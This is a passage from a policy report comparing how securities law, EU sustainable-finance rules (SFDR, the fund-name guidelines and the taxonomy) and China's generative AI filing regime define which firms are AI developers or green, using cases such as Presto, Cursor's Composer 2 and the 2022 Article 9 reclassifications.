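| Presto | Securities Act, section 17(a)(2); Exchange Act, section 13(a), and rules on accurate reports and internal controls | Order to stop, no fine |
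| Saniger, criminal case | Securities fraud and wire fraud | Pleaded not guilty; up to 20 years in prison on each charge |
| Saniger, SEC's civil case | Securities Act, section 17(a); Exchange Act, section 10(b), and Rule 10b-5 | The SEC wants penalties, repayment of gains and a ban on running public companies |

The penalties for the companies were small. The SEC imposed no penalty on Presto, which had raised about $55.5 million from investors in September 2022, partly because the company had cooperated and its finances were poor. Individuals can face harsher penalties. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company, pleaded guilty in a criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The SEC had accused the executive of inventing results for Kubient's AI fraud detector, though prosecutors described the criminal case as accounting fraud.

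Because companies have settled without admitting the SEC's findings, courts have said little about how much exaggeration the law allows. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's note, calls Saniger's case the first about AI claims to head for trial. It also says the SEC is "not writing new law". The agency brought similar cases over Theranos's blood tests and Nikola's trucks.

These laws prohibit statements that mislead investors or clients, so an authority can enforce them without deciding who is an AI developer. Presto could have avoided the first problem by telling investors that Hi Auto supplied the technology. These laws would not then have required Presto to test the system or report its failures.

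A company can also develop AI and lie about it. Presto had built its own speech recognition by the time it made its second set of false claims. According to prosecutors, Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to improve it. It may therefore have done some real development while people in a call centre made customers' purchases.

### Who made Composer 2

Even a true claim to be an AI company can be ambiguous. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, released a programming model called Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and asked Cursor to explain. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi and had not mentioned this at the launch, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

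Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead reports the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. On that reading, Cursor's share of the total would be larger, because any later training would add to it. Both versions come from Cursor's own account.

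Dividing Cursor's share by Moonshot's shows how much it added to the original model:

75% ÷ 25% = 3

Cursor is far above the European Commission's one-third threshold for modifiers, while Firm B, the invented start-up, is well below it at a tenth. Both could still advertise "our model", which can mean that a firm trained the model from scratch, trained an existing one further or only put its name on it, as Presto did with Hi Auto's technology.

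Calling Composer 2 Cursor's model also leaves out Moonshot's responsibilities. Moonshot chose the data for the original model and trained it, while Cursor decided what to change and sold the result. If the finished model had a dangerous fault, investigators might need information from both companies. A capability test would not separate their contributions, because it measures the finished product. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own programming test, compared with 44.2 for the previous version and 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

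Cursor's role in building its models has kept changing. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, used the same Kimi base, but Cursor's own training made up 85% of the compute, according to handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company is now training new models from scratch. Cursor could call all of these "our model", so a regulator would have to ask about each one.

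### Firms that deny being AI developers

There is much less evidence of underclaiming. None of these studies and cases involves a firm that denied being an AI developer to avoid a legal duty. The closest parallel is companies that removed ".com" from their names after the crash of 2000. Rau, who worked on the original study, describes a follow-up that found they earned abnormal returns of about 64% over the 60 days around the announcement of the change. Managers evidently drop a label when it becomes a burden, though here the burden came from investors rather than a law.

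The SEC has begun to look for companies that hide their use of AI as well as those that boast about it. Its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that SEC lawyers are watching for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. This might expose some companies that hide their use of AI, but the SEC is still concerned with whether investors were misled.

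Researchers would have trouble finding companies that understate their AI work with the methods they use to detect AI washing, because those methods start from a company's statements. Karasan, for instance, does not treat a filing with no AI passages as evidence that the company uses no AI. Firm C, the retailer that trained a large model, could truthfully describe itself as a chain of shops and never appear in a study of exaggerated AI claims.

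A regulator could compare a firm's denial that it develops AI with what the firm has told investors. If Presto had told an AI regulator in 2022 that it merely used a supplier's system, its filings about "our technology" would have contradicted that claim, and the firm would have had to explain which statement was misleading. This check works only on firms that have boasted about their AI, so it would not help with Firm C.

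## European fund categories that became marketing labels

European fund managers choose each fund's legal category as well as its name, whereas a company that puts "AI" in its name does not change its legal status. Since March 2021, the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) has placed extra duties on funds presented as green or socially responsible, and managers decide which of their funds those are. The EU has spent several years working to fix the problems this caused.

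### Articles 8 and 9

The SFDR requires fund managers to tell investors how they deal with environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Managers must disclose more about two categories of fund, which are named after articles of the law. Article 8 funds promote environmental or social features, and Article 9 funds have sustainable investment as their objective. Managers must explain how each fund achieves those features or pursues that objective. The industry calls all other funds Article 6 funds.

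Article 8 set no minimum standard, so a fund that only avoided tobacco companies could qualify. Article 9 depended on the term "sustainable investment", which the law defined by three conditions. The money had to go into an activity that contributed to an environmental or social objective, the investment could not significantly harm any other such objective, and the company had to be well governed. The law did not specify how large the contribution had to be, or how to count a company when only part of its business contributed.

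Suppose a fund puts €60 million into a company that makes only trains and €40 million into an engineering group that earns a quarter of its revenue from wind turbines. Both companies pass the tests for harm and governance. A manager who counts whole companies can report that 100% of the fund is in sustainable investments. A manager who counts by revenue gets a lower figure:

€60 million + (25% × €40 million) = €70 million, or 70% of the fund

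The law allowed both methods.

Salespeople soon called Article 8 funds "light green" and Article 9 funds "dark green". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reports criticism that the SFDR had become a "de facto labeling system". A Commission expert quoted by Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, said that this was never the intention, but that the industry needed a way to advertise ESG funds and used the disclosure law.

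Funds that added ESG words to their names received 9% more new money, and 16% more if the words were environmental, according to a presentation by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026), which coordinates the EU's national financial regulators. That result concerns names rather than the Article 8 and 9 categories, but the two often went together. In 2023, ESMA found ESG words in the names of most of the Article 9 funds and a third of the Article 8 funds it sampled, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq.

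Fund managers had more reason to overclaim Article 8 or 9 status than to underclaim it, because the label's benefits outweighed the extra paperwork. Legislators might have expected the opposite. A legal category of "frontier AI developer" could attract firms in the same way if its duties were light and customers took it as a sign of quality.

### The moves of late 2022

In July 2021 the Commission clarified that an Article 9 fund could hold only sustainable investments, apart from cash and assets held to reduce risk. Many Article 9 funds held substantial amounts of other assets. The EU's financial regulators repeated the restriction in June 2022, and managers also faced a deadline of January 2023. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission simplifies transparency rules for sustainable financial products* notes that more detailed rules began to apply that month. These included standard forms on which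 managers had to state each fund's minimum share of sustainable investments.

In the last three months of 2022, managers moved about 300 funds from Article 9 to Article 8, according to the fund-data company Morningstar. The funds held about €175 billion, or some 40% of the money in Article 9 funds. Amundi, Europe's largest fund manager, moved nearly all of its Article 9 funds, worth about €45 billion.

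Managers could make any of these moves without selling anything. Many of the funds tracked climate indexes that met EU standards, and their managers had assumed that this was enough for Article 9. In April 2023 the Commission confirmed that it was, and some managers moved funds back. A fund could therefore have gone from Article 9 to Article 8 and back while holding much the same shares.

The Commission also said in April 2023 that the SFDR set no minimum for contribution, harm or governance, and that managers had to make their own assessments and disclose their assumptions. As a result, the manager in the example who counted whole companies could stay in Article 9 with 100%, while the one who counted by revenue had to leave with 70%. The strict threshold had penalised the more cautious calculation. A compute threshold would have the same fault if each developer could decide which training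 runs to count.

### Greenwashing or unclear rules

Campaign groups repeatedly accused fund managers of greenwashing because of their fossil-fuel investments, and some research supports the concern. In a 2023 working paper for the French markets regulator, Darpeix and Demartini examined the fossil-fuel investments of French funds in each SFDR category at the end of 2021. According to ESMA (2025), they concluded that under disclosure-based rules, funds could act differently from how their investors expected.

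Managers could answer that the law was vague when they classified their funds and that the authorities explained it afterwards. Freshfields says the industry often considered the tests for harm and governance tricky to apply. The EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, has largely accepted the complaint. Teixeira Alves (2026) reports in *Acordo europeu sobre finanças sustentáveis prevê regras mais simples e menos encargos* that she said complexity and unclear rules could themselves create a risk of greenwashing.

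Both sides may be right. The definition was vague enough that managers could put so many funds in the greener categories without clearly breaking the law, and they had a reason to do so because those categories attracted extra money from investors. The 2022 moves are weak evidence of dishonesty, because a manager acting in good faith would also have moved a fund once the Commission insisted on 100%.

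### Rules for fund names

ESMA regulated fund names because it did not have the power to rewrite the SFDR. In May 2024 it published guidelines for funds with ESG words in their names, and existing funds had until 21 May 2025 to comply. The guidelines set stricter conditions for more demanding words.

| Words in the name | Minimum share of investments | Companies the fund must exclude |
|---|---|---|
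| Social, governance or transition terms | 80% serving the fund's stated environmental or social aims | Those involved in controversial weapons or tobacco, and those that violate UN or OECD standards of conduct |
| Environmental or impact terms, including "ESG" | The same 80% | The same companies, plus those above set limits for fossil-fuel revenue |
| Sustainability terms | The same 80%, and at least 50% in sustainable investments | The same as for environmental terms |

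"Transition" funds also need a clear and measurable path to transition, and "impact" funds a positive and measurable impact.

The fossil-fuel limits are exact. A fund must exclude any company that earns at least 1% of its revenue from coal, 10% from oil, or 50% from gas or from generating electricity with high emissions. But there is no official list of these companies. Managers compile their own lists or buy them, so two managers may exclude different companies. The 50% condition for sustainable investments also relies on the SFDR's loose definition of that term, which the guidelines could not change.

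To see how managers responded, ESMA read the notices that the 25 largest EU fund managers sent to shareholders. The notices that mentioned the guidelines covered 924 funds. Managers changed the names of 600 and the written investment policies of 530, so roughly 200 funds changed both and 400 changed only their names. Of the 600 renamed funds, 61% dropped every ESG word and 21% switched to a less demanding one, for example by replacing "sustainable" with "ESG". These proportions describe only funds whose managers announced a change, and other ESG funds may not have needed one. Morningstar estimated that about 1,450 funds, or 30% of those subject to the guidelines, had changed their names since January 2024.

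It is harder to tell how many funds changed their holdings. Some managers already avoided the excluded companies and only had to put this in writing, so a new policy does not prove that a fund sold anything. ESMA measured total holdings instead of counting the funds that sold. From April 2024 to May 2025, funds that kept ESG words in their names reduced their holdings in companies above the fossil-fuel limits by more than 40%, or about €5 billion. Funds that dropped the words reduced theirs by only about €500 million. The guidelines probably caused only part of the decline among funds that kept the words, since investors were withdrawing money from those funds and the decline had started before ESMA published the final text.

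Renaming had a larger effect on the holdings of funds with green names. ESMA examined the portfolios of 4,017 funds that used ESG words before or after the change, using a list of fossil-fuel companies compiled by the environmental group Urgewald. Funds with environmental or sustainability terms in their names before the change held €17.4 billion in companies above the limits. Funds with those terms after the change held €5.9 billion. ESMA used the same mid-2025 portfolios for both figures, so the fall comes from name changes and not from selling shares. Most of the difference was the €11.1 billion held by funds that no longer had any ESG word in their names.

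Those sums are small next to the €1,995 billion that the 4,017 funds managed. Before the name changes, the funds together had about 0.9% of their money in companies above the limits, and more than half had none. Most did not need to sell much, at least by this measure, which covers only fossil fuels. Managers with more to sell were more likely to rename their funds, and each additional percentage point of a portfolio in excluded companies raised that probability by about two percentage points.

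Almost half of the funds that removed all their ESG words replaced them with "Screened", "Select", "Scored", "Advanced" or "Committed". The German campaign group Finanzwende accused 674 funds of using new names to get around the climate rules. Whether it is right depends on how investors read the new words. A fund that holds oil shares and stops calling itself sustainable has corrected a misleading name. But if investors take "Screened" to mean much the same as "sustainable", the new name misleads them too, and the guidelines do not cover it. ESMA says it will monitor the new terms.

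Rules about names suit a law against misleading investors, because removing the misleading name removes the harm. A safety law needs a different kind of rule, because if Firm B, the invented start-up, changed "our own model" to "our assistant" in its advertising, the model would be just as dangerous.

### The new categories

On 20 November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing Articles 8 and 9 with three categories that have entry conditions. "Sustainable" funds would pursue a sustainability objective. "Transition" funds would back businesses and projects that are not yet sustainable but are making credible progress towards it. "ESG basics" funds would consider sustainability when choosing investments, beyond managing risk, without meeting the conditions for the other two. Each category would require at least 70% of the portfolio to follow the sustainability strategy the fund claims. All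 three would exclude controversial weapons and tobacco, and the first two would have broader exclusions for fossil fuels, according to the National Law Review.

The proposal also dropped the concept of a "sustainable investment", and with it the separate tests for harm and governance. The term had caused much of the trouble in Article 9, but the tests were a safeguard. Eurosif (2026), a sustainable finance association, objected that the "sustainable" category would no longer include the principle of doing no significant harm. Some investors also disliked losing disclosures about a management firm as a whole (Portfolio Institutional, 2025).

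The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal on 19 November 2026, as reported in *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek* by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The deal keeps the three categories and the 70% minimum, and only funds in a category may make ESG claims in their names and marketing. Funds sold only to professional investors can choose whether to follow the classification rules. Both institutions still have to formally approve the text, which will apply two years after publication, so Articles 8 and 9 will remain in use until at least late 2028.

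Fund managers and campaigners will probably argue most about the "transition" category. A fossil-fuel company can qualify if it has a dated plan to cut emissions in line with the Paris climate agreement and devotes 20% of its capital spending to activities that meet the EU's technical criteria for being green. That share must rise over time. When a parliamentary committee backed a similar 20% condition in September, Eurosif warned that such tests could admit companies that make isolated green investments while expanding their fossil-fuel business.

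The Parliament's lead negotiator, Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy, also introduced a disclaimer. A fund that uses the sustainability disclosures without meeting the criteria for a category has to say so, according to *Green finance reform* (2026), a statement from his political group, Renew Europe. Investors will then see a warning where the fund's status might otherwise have been unclear.

The categories are voluntary, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes. A manager who stays out avoids the conditions but gives up ESG advertising, which matters when green names attract money. Legislators could not expect the same arrangement to work for AI developers, because Firm C, the retailer with a large model of its own, sells groceries and would lose nothing by staying out.

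### What definitions and supervision each fixed

Better definitions produced most of the changes that ESMA could measure. Managers moved funds out of Article 9 before the detailed rules took effect, and renamed others before the deadline for the guidelines. In both cases, a clearer condition led managers to drop a label from hundreds of funds without an authority having to pursue each one. The fossil-fuel limits were much more useful than the "sustainable investment" test, because an outsider with a list of companies could apply the limits, while two honest managers could apply the test to the same portfolio and get different answers.

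National supervisors deal with managers who knowingly break the rule. They review a fund's binding investment policy and compare it with what the fund holds. Under the name guidelines, they should investigate a fund that falls below a threshold unless the breach is passive, such as one caused by a change in market prices, according to Mondaq. ESMA's study does not count the funds that supervisors corrected, so it cannot show how much their work added.

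Authorities can also punish false advertising without a precise definition of a green fund. In 2025, German prosecutors fined the fund manager DWS €25 million for advertising that exaggerated how central sustainability was to its business. As in the American cases over AI washing, the prosecutors only had to show that the firm's claims did not match what it did.

The definitions might have achieved much less if supervisors couldn't see what funds owned. Funds report their holdings regularly, and commercial databases collect the reports, so ESMA could check thousands of portfolios from its own offices. AI developers publish no comparable record of their training runs.

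## The EU taxonomy of green activities

The new "transition" category for funds takes its technical criteria from another EU law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2020/852* (2020), usually called the Taxonomy Regulation. This law classifies economic activities, such as making cement or generating power from wind, rather than companies. A company reports what share of its business comes from activities that qualify as environmentally sustainable, for example 25%, which an industry code could not express.

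### From eligible to aligned

A company assesses each of its activities in four steps, starting with whether the activity is on the EU's list. Listed activities are "eligible", which means only that the EU has written criteria for them. Most entries refer to NACE industry codes, but the written description determines what each entry covers. The list excludes both coal power and hairdressing, so a low eligible share does not show that a company does harm.

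Next, the activity must contribute substantially to at least one of six objectives: limiting climate change, adapting to it, protecting water and seas, reusing materials, preventing pollution, and protecting biodiversity. The Commission decides what counts as substantial by setting "technical screening criteria" for each activity. For several ways of generating electricity, including geothermal power, the criterion is life-cycle emissions below 100 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour (kWh). CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, includes other greenhouse gases, weighted by how much they warm the climate. Life-cycle emissions include those from building the plant and producing its fuel. Wind and solar farms are so far below the limit that their operators don't have to calculate their emissions.

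The activity must also avoid significant harm to the other five objectives. A hydroelectric dam with very low emissions can fail this test if migrating fish cannot get past it. Finally, the company must meet minimum safeguards on human rights and labour, drawn from OECD and UN standards. An activity that passes all four steps is "aligned".

Take an invented utility that earns 60% of its turnover from eligible activities and 25% from aligned ones.

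| Activity | Share of turnover | Share of capital spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power, and reselling power bought from others | 40% | 10% | Not eligible |
| Gas plants that emit 350 g per kWh and run most of the year | 25% | 5% | Eligible, but emissions are too high |
| An old dam that blocks fish | 10% | 5% | Eligible, but harms biodiversity |
| Wind farms | 25% | 80% | Aligned |

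Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as new plants, and by that measure the same utility is 90% eligible and 80% aligned. Turnover mostly reflects plants the company built years ago, while capital spending shows what it is building now. Investors need both figures because a utility could advertise the 80% while still earning most of its money from coal and gas, and one large wind farm could raise the capital spending figure for a single year. If the utility failed the minimum safeguards, both aligned shares would fall to zero.

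Real utilities show a similar difference. The accounting firm EY (2026) studied the 2024 reports of 332 listed companies, none of them banks or insurers, in 20 European countries. On average, the 39 power companies and utilities among them had 32% of their turnover and 55% of their capital spending in aligned activities. The 16 oil and gas companies averaged 20% of capital spending, the share that the new "transition" funds will require of a fossil-fuel company, so a typical one may already meet that part of the test.

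Reporting a percentage removes the reward that companies like Rock of Ages had for getting just over 50% of sales. A company that goes from 49% to 51% aligned reports a figure two points higher but gains no new status. However, the sharp cutoff has only moved from the company to the activity, since a geothermal plant counts in full if it emits 99 g per kWh but not at all if it emits 101 g. Anyone who uses the percentages can also add a new cutoff, as the EU has done with the 20% condition for funds.

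A law on AI could follow the same design and attach duties to the activity of training a large model, whoever does it. Firm C, the retailer, would have duties for its model but none for its shops, and regulators would not have to decide whether the whole firm is an AI company. Screening criteria, such as a minimum amount of training compute, could exempt firms with small AI teams.

### What companies report

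Most of the business that companies report as eligible turns out not to be aligned. EY's averages for 2024 were:

| Measure | Eligible | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 36% | 10% |
| Capital spending | 46% | 16% |
| Operating spending | 36% | 12% |

These are simple averages, so a small company counts as much as a large one. They also don't show how widely companies vary. Just over half of the 332 had no aligned turnover, while 13, including nine utilities, were above 50% on all three measures. ISS-Corporate's *What the EU Taxonomy Is Revealing About Corporate Transition Readiness* similarly found that just over half of nearly 1,700 companies reported no aligned turnover or capital spending.

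Part of the gap between eligible and aligned turnover is an intended result of the law. Vehicle makers and transport companies had 70% of their turnover in eligible activities but only 11% in aligned ones. Making cars is an eligible activity, but making petrol cars does not meet the criteria for alignment.

Another part comes from paperwork. According to ISS-Corporate, companies often lack the evidence for the test of significant harm, particularly a climate risk assessment for each site. A property company may have energy certificates for its buildings but keep them in several departments. Among companies with eligible turnover, well over 60% of large and medium-sized companies reported some aligned turnover, compared with 40% of small ones. Small companies may be in less suitable industries, but they also have fewer people to collect documents. ISS-Corporate sells help with this reporting,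 so it has a reason to stress the paperwork, but EY also found companies that reported cautiously because they could not document their results.

An aligned share therefore measures both how green a company is and how well it can prove it. Green companies that cannot prove it become false exclusions, but few of them have much reason to object, because the regulation does not penalise a company for reporting 0%. But if an AI law also left the burden of proof with the firm, a developer that failed to document its training runs would escape its duties.

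### Errors and costs

About 12% of the companies in EY's study corrected eligible or aligned figures from the year before, a smaller proportion than in the previous study. Auditors had checked the taxonomy figures of 286 of the 332 companies, but only six got "reasonable" assurance, the level that investors expect for financial accounts. The rest got "limited" assurance, for which an auditor does less work and reports only whether anything seemed wrong. EY says the checks exposed significant gaps in companies' records. Sixty-nine companies reported that they did not comply with the minimum safeguards, and 51 of them gave no explanation.

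National supervisors also found problems in sustainability statements. ESMA's *Report on 2025 Corporate reporting enforcement and regulatory activities* (2026) covers 367 that they examined in 2025. They took action against 109 companies, nearly always by telling them to make corrections in their next statement. Of the actions on statements under the older of two sets of reporting rules, 84% concerned taxonomy figures. The supervisors chose companies partly by risk, so these results do not show how common errors are among companies in general.

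The 84% may even count in the taxonomy's favour. ESMA suggests that supervisors concentrated on the taxonomy because its requirements are more specific than the rest of the older rules, so they could tell when a company had broken them. Even with detailed technical tests, however, some companies still relied on self-description. One had stated that its activities met the criteria without explaining how it had assessed them, and supervisors had seen several such cases. They agreed that companies have to explain their assessments.

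Much of the cost of compliance is staff time. Engineers, lawyers and accountants have to divide the business into activities, test each one and match the results to the financial accounts, and many companies still collect the data by hand. The total in euros is less clear. In the *Consultation Paper on Technical Advice on selected KPIs* (July 2026), ESMA was still asking companies what it cost them to report operating spending, several years after they had started doing so.

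That measure seems to offer little in return. It leaves out wages and raw materials, and at the typical company ESMA examined it covered only about 5% of operating costs. Accounts rarely show the relevant items separately, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure. In July, ESMA preferred to limit the measure to research and development. It sent the Commission its final advice in October, in its *Final Report on Technical Advice on selected KPIs* (2026).

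### The dispute over gas and nuclear power

An exact number makes it easier to tell who passes, but regulators still have to choose the number. The taxonomy's first climate criteria, adopted in 2021, left out nuclear power and fossil gas. In 2022 the Commission added both, with their own conditions.

| Condition | Gas power | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Below 100 g CO2e per kWh over the life cycle, or one of two looser limits: direct emissions below 270 g per kWh, or an average of 550 kg a year for each kilowatt of capacity over 20 years | Below 100 g CO2e per kWh over the life cycle |
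| Last date for permits | End of 2030 under the looser limits | 2045 for new plants, 2040 for extending the life of old ones |
| Other main conditions | Under the looser limits, the plant must replace one that burns coal or oil, and switch fully to renewable or low-carbon gas by the end of 2035 | The country must have a plan for a high-level waste site that operates by 2050 |

The 550 kg limit works differently from the others because it depends on how often a plant runs. For a gas plant that emits 350 g, or 0.35 kg, per kWh:

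550 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 1,570 hours a year at full power, or about 18% of the time

A plant that runs only when there is little wind or sun can therefore qualify, even though it emits more than three times as much per kWh as a geothermal plant is allowed to. The utility's gas plants in the example don't qualify because they run most of the year.

Critics see the 2022 act as capture, in which the interests affected by a rule gain control of its content. Enerdata's *EU Court upholds nuclear and gas green label, rejects Austria's challenge* says the Commission acted under pressure from countries including France, Poland and Romania. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants, and Poland wanted gas to replace some of its coal. Energy Connects' *Nuclear, Gas Win EU Court Boost in Blow to Green Groups* (2025) reports that activists fear the nuclear and gas industries will use the green label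 to get billions of euros in state aid and cheaper private finance.

Defenders can answer that the regulation always allowed for "transitional" activities, which have no feasible low-carbon alternative yet. They can also point to the deadlines and to the European Parliament's vote in July 2022, when 278 members voted to reject the act, short of the 353 needed.

Austria, supported by Luxembourg, asked the EU's General Court to annul the act. France, Poland and seven other countries supported the Commission. The court dismissed the case on 10 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), the judges held that the Commission had stayed within its powers. They found that the Commission was entitled to conclude that nuclear power has almost no greenhouse gas emissions, and that low-carbon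 alternatives could not yet meet demand continuously and reliably on a sufficient scale. They also found that the Commission had taken enough account of accidents and radioactive waste, and did not have to consider uranium mining. They called Austria's arguments about droughts too speculative. On gas, they accepted an approach that reduces emissions in stages while keeping energy supplies secure.

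Austria's environment ministry called the result "very regrettable", according to ESG Post's *Austria loses EU court fight over 'green' label for gas and nuclear*. The renewable energy federation EREF (2025), whose members compete with gas and nuclear companies for investment, called it "a blank cheque for gas and nuclear" and objected that it lets the Commission settle politically sensitive questions through technical rules. That discretion has also protected other energy sources. The court sided with the Commission the same day in cases about bioenergy and wind power, according to Linklaters' *EU General Court upholds Commission's classification of nuclear energy and natural gas*.

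The court decided only whether the Commission could draw the line where it did, so whether it should have remains open. The charge of capture is more convincing for gas than for nuclear power. Nuclear plants easily meet the ordinary 100 g limit, and the argument about them is over waste and accidents, which belong to the test of significant harm. Most gas plants cannot meet the limit, so the Commission gave them easier limits. Backup plants may well be necessary while countries build more wind and solar power, but investors probably do not expect "sustainable" to include a gas plant that runs for 1,570 hours a year.

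### China's green bond catalogue

China changed its list in the other direction. Its Green Bond Endorsed Project Catalogue sets out the projects companies can fund with bonds they sell as green. The 2015 edition included "clean coal", meaning projects that process or burn coal with less air pollution. In April 2021 the central bank and two other authorities issued a new edition without it.

Both readings are possible here too. Including coal helped a powerful industry raise money, but it also suited a policy against smog, since cleaner plants emit less soot and sulphur. These plants still emit a lot of carbon dioxide, and China had promised in 2020 to become carbon neutral by 2060. Removing coal brought the catalogue into line with that promise. It also helped Chinese banks and companies sell green bonds to foreign investors, many of whom did not accept coal as green. Coal companies lost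 the label but could still borrow through ordinary bonds and loans.

### Simplified reporting since 2025

The EU has also been cutting back what companies must report. The Commission proposed changes in February 2025, and new reporting rules have applied since January 2026. EY says the new rules remove 64% of the data points in the reporting forms. Companies no longer have to assess activities that together make up less than 10% of the measure they are reporting, such as turnover. A separate law reduced the number of companies that must report on sustainability. WU Vienna's *Taxonomy Regulation* gives the new limits as 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover.

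The 10% exemption makes sense for a system meant to inform investors, who care most about a company's main business. In a safety law, it could leave out what legislators were worried about, such as Firm C's large model.

The environmental group WWF told EUbusiness that the 2025 package removes the ambition from EU sustainable finance rules "under the guise of 'simplification'". But the Commission's own expert advisers had also wanted simpler rules. ESG Today's *EU Platform on Sustainable Finance Releases Proposals to Reduce EU Taxonomy Reporting* describes their plan to cut the reporting burden by a third, partly by exempting minor activities. The advisers' case is supported by the low value of the operating-spending figures. WWF's complaint is stronger where whole companies stop reporting, because investors then lose useful figures too.

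The new forms also drop the separate pages for gas and nuclear power. Those pages had helped investors who disagreed with the 2022 act exclude gas and nuclear from their own calculations. Companies still report figures for each activity, so investors should be able to find the information, but with more effort.

Changing the rules has made results harder to compare from year to year. For the 2025 financial year, companies could choose between the old rules and the new ones, according to Debevoise's *Taxonomy Reporting Following EU Omnibus Review* (2026). Banks report a "green asset ratio", the share of their assets that finances aligned activities. ING's *European Taxonomy disclosures 2025* found that the average ratio had risen by three percentage points to 7%, largely because the new method leaves more assets out of the total. Suppose a bank has €4 billion of green loans and €100 billion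 of assets, and the new method excludes €43 billion of the assets:

old ratio: 4 ÷ 100 = 4%

new ratio: 4 ÷ (100 − 43) ≈ 7%

The bank has not made a single new green loan.

On 26 November 2026 the Commission also adopted revised screening criteria. The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny* (2026) reports that the revisions remove requirements the Commission considers unnecessary or duplicated, and clarify how companies can show that they comply. The €1.2 trillion in the title is the capital that companies have invested in aligned activities since 2021. This figure does not show how much they would have invested without the taxonomy. Parliament and the Council have four months to examine the changes and can extend this period by two months. The new criteria will take effect in 2028, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Еврокомиссия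 упростила критерии таксономии ЕС* (2026).

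## AI laws that define developers by product

Some AI laws apply to products based on what they do, whatever the size of the model inside, much as the EU taxonomy classifies companies by their activities. China requires firms to report many of the generative AI services they offer to the public. Colorado has passed two laws on software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Under such laws, a start-up with a small model can have duties even when a laboratory with a far larger model has none.

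### China's trigger

China's main rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, according to China Daily. They apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company that builds a model only for its own staff. Providers must undergo a security assessment and make an official filing if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity".

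That phrase is older than ChatGPT. A 2018 regulation applied it to forums, blogs, chat groups, live streams and other services that let people address the public or organise it to act. It also appears in 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and 2023 rules on synthetic media, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun. The phrase suggests that the government was thinking about what citizens read and how they organise rather than how capable a model is.

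Read literally, the phrase would exclude many products, but firms have filed even for products that seem unlikely to stir up public opinion. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports that a Mercedes-Benz sales company filed its virtual assistant, which uses a model from Douyin, the company behind China's version of TikTok. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* tells foreign companies that any use of an AI model requires at least a registration. Mercedes may have filed out of caution, and AppInChina gains from a broad reading because it sells help with entering the Chinese market. Still, in practice the trigger seems close to "generative AI offered to the public".

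### Filing and registration

A firm with its own model assesses the model's security and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which passes them to the national office. Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a city government guide, describes this process. Technical guidance from 2024 told firms to prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination. The model had to answer at least 90% of a 1,000-question sample acceptably. By February 2026, the average filing in Beijing took two months, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

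A firm whose product directly calls a model that another firm has already filed can register with the local office, which is a simpler procedure than a full filing. According to AppInChina, the firm needs a full filing if it trains the model further or runs its own copy. Firm B, the hypothetical start-up that adapted an open-weight model, would therefore have to file. Unlike the EU's test for modified models, this rule sets no minimum amount of training. A reason for this strictness is that firms that modify a model can undo its safety training.

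| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The October totals come from 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the June totals from AppInChina, the 2025 totals from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the 2024 totals from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. In the first ten months of 2026, filings rose by two-thirds and registrations more than doubled. One firm can file several services, so the table does not show how many developers there are.

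Some of the filed models are small enough to run on a phone. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven on-phone services, including Apple's, Samsung's and Huawei's, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. ModelBest, a Chinese start-up that supplies models for Samsung phones, released a one-billion-parameter model in May, about 1/400 the size of the largest Llama 3 model. When Apple wanted to offer its service on tablets and laptops too, it filed those uses, according to a November headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

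### Finding services that have not filed

Apps on the market must show which model they use and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product page. Firms that disclose nothing are therefore much easier to notice than they were under the New York policy that led to "null compliance". If an app shows no number, the firm behind it is either breaking the rules or relying on the argument that the app has no "public opinion attributes", and an official can ask the firm which it is.

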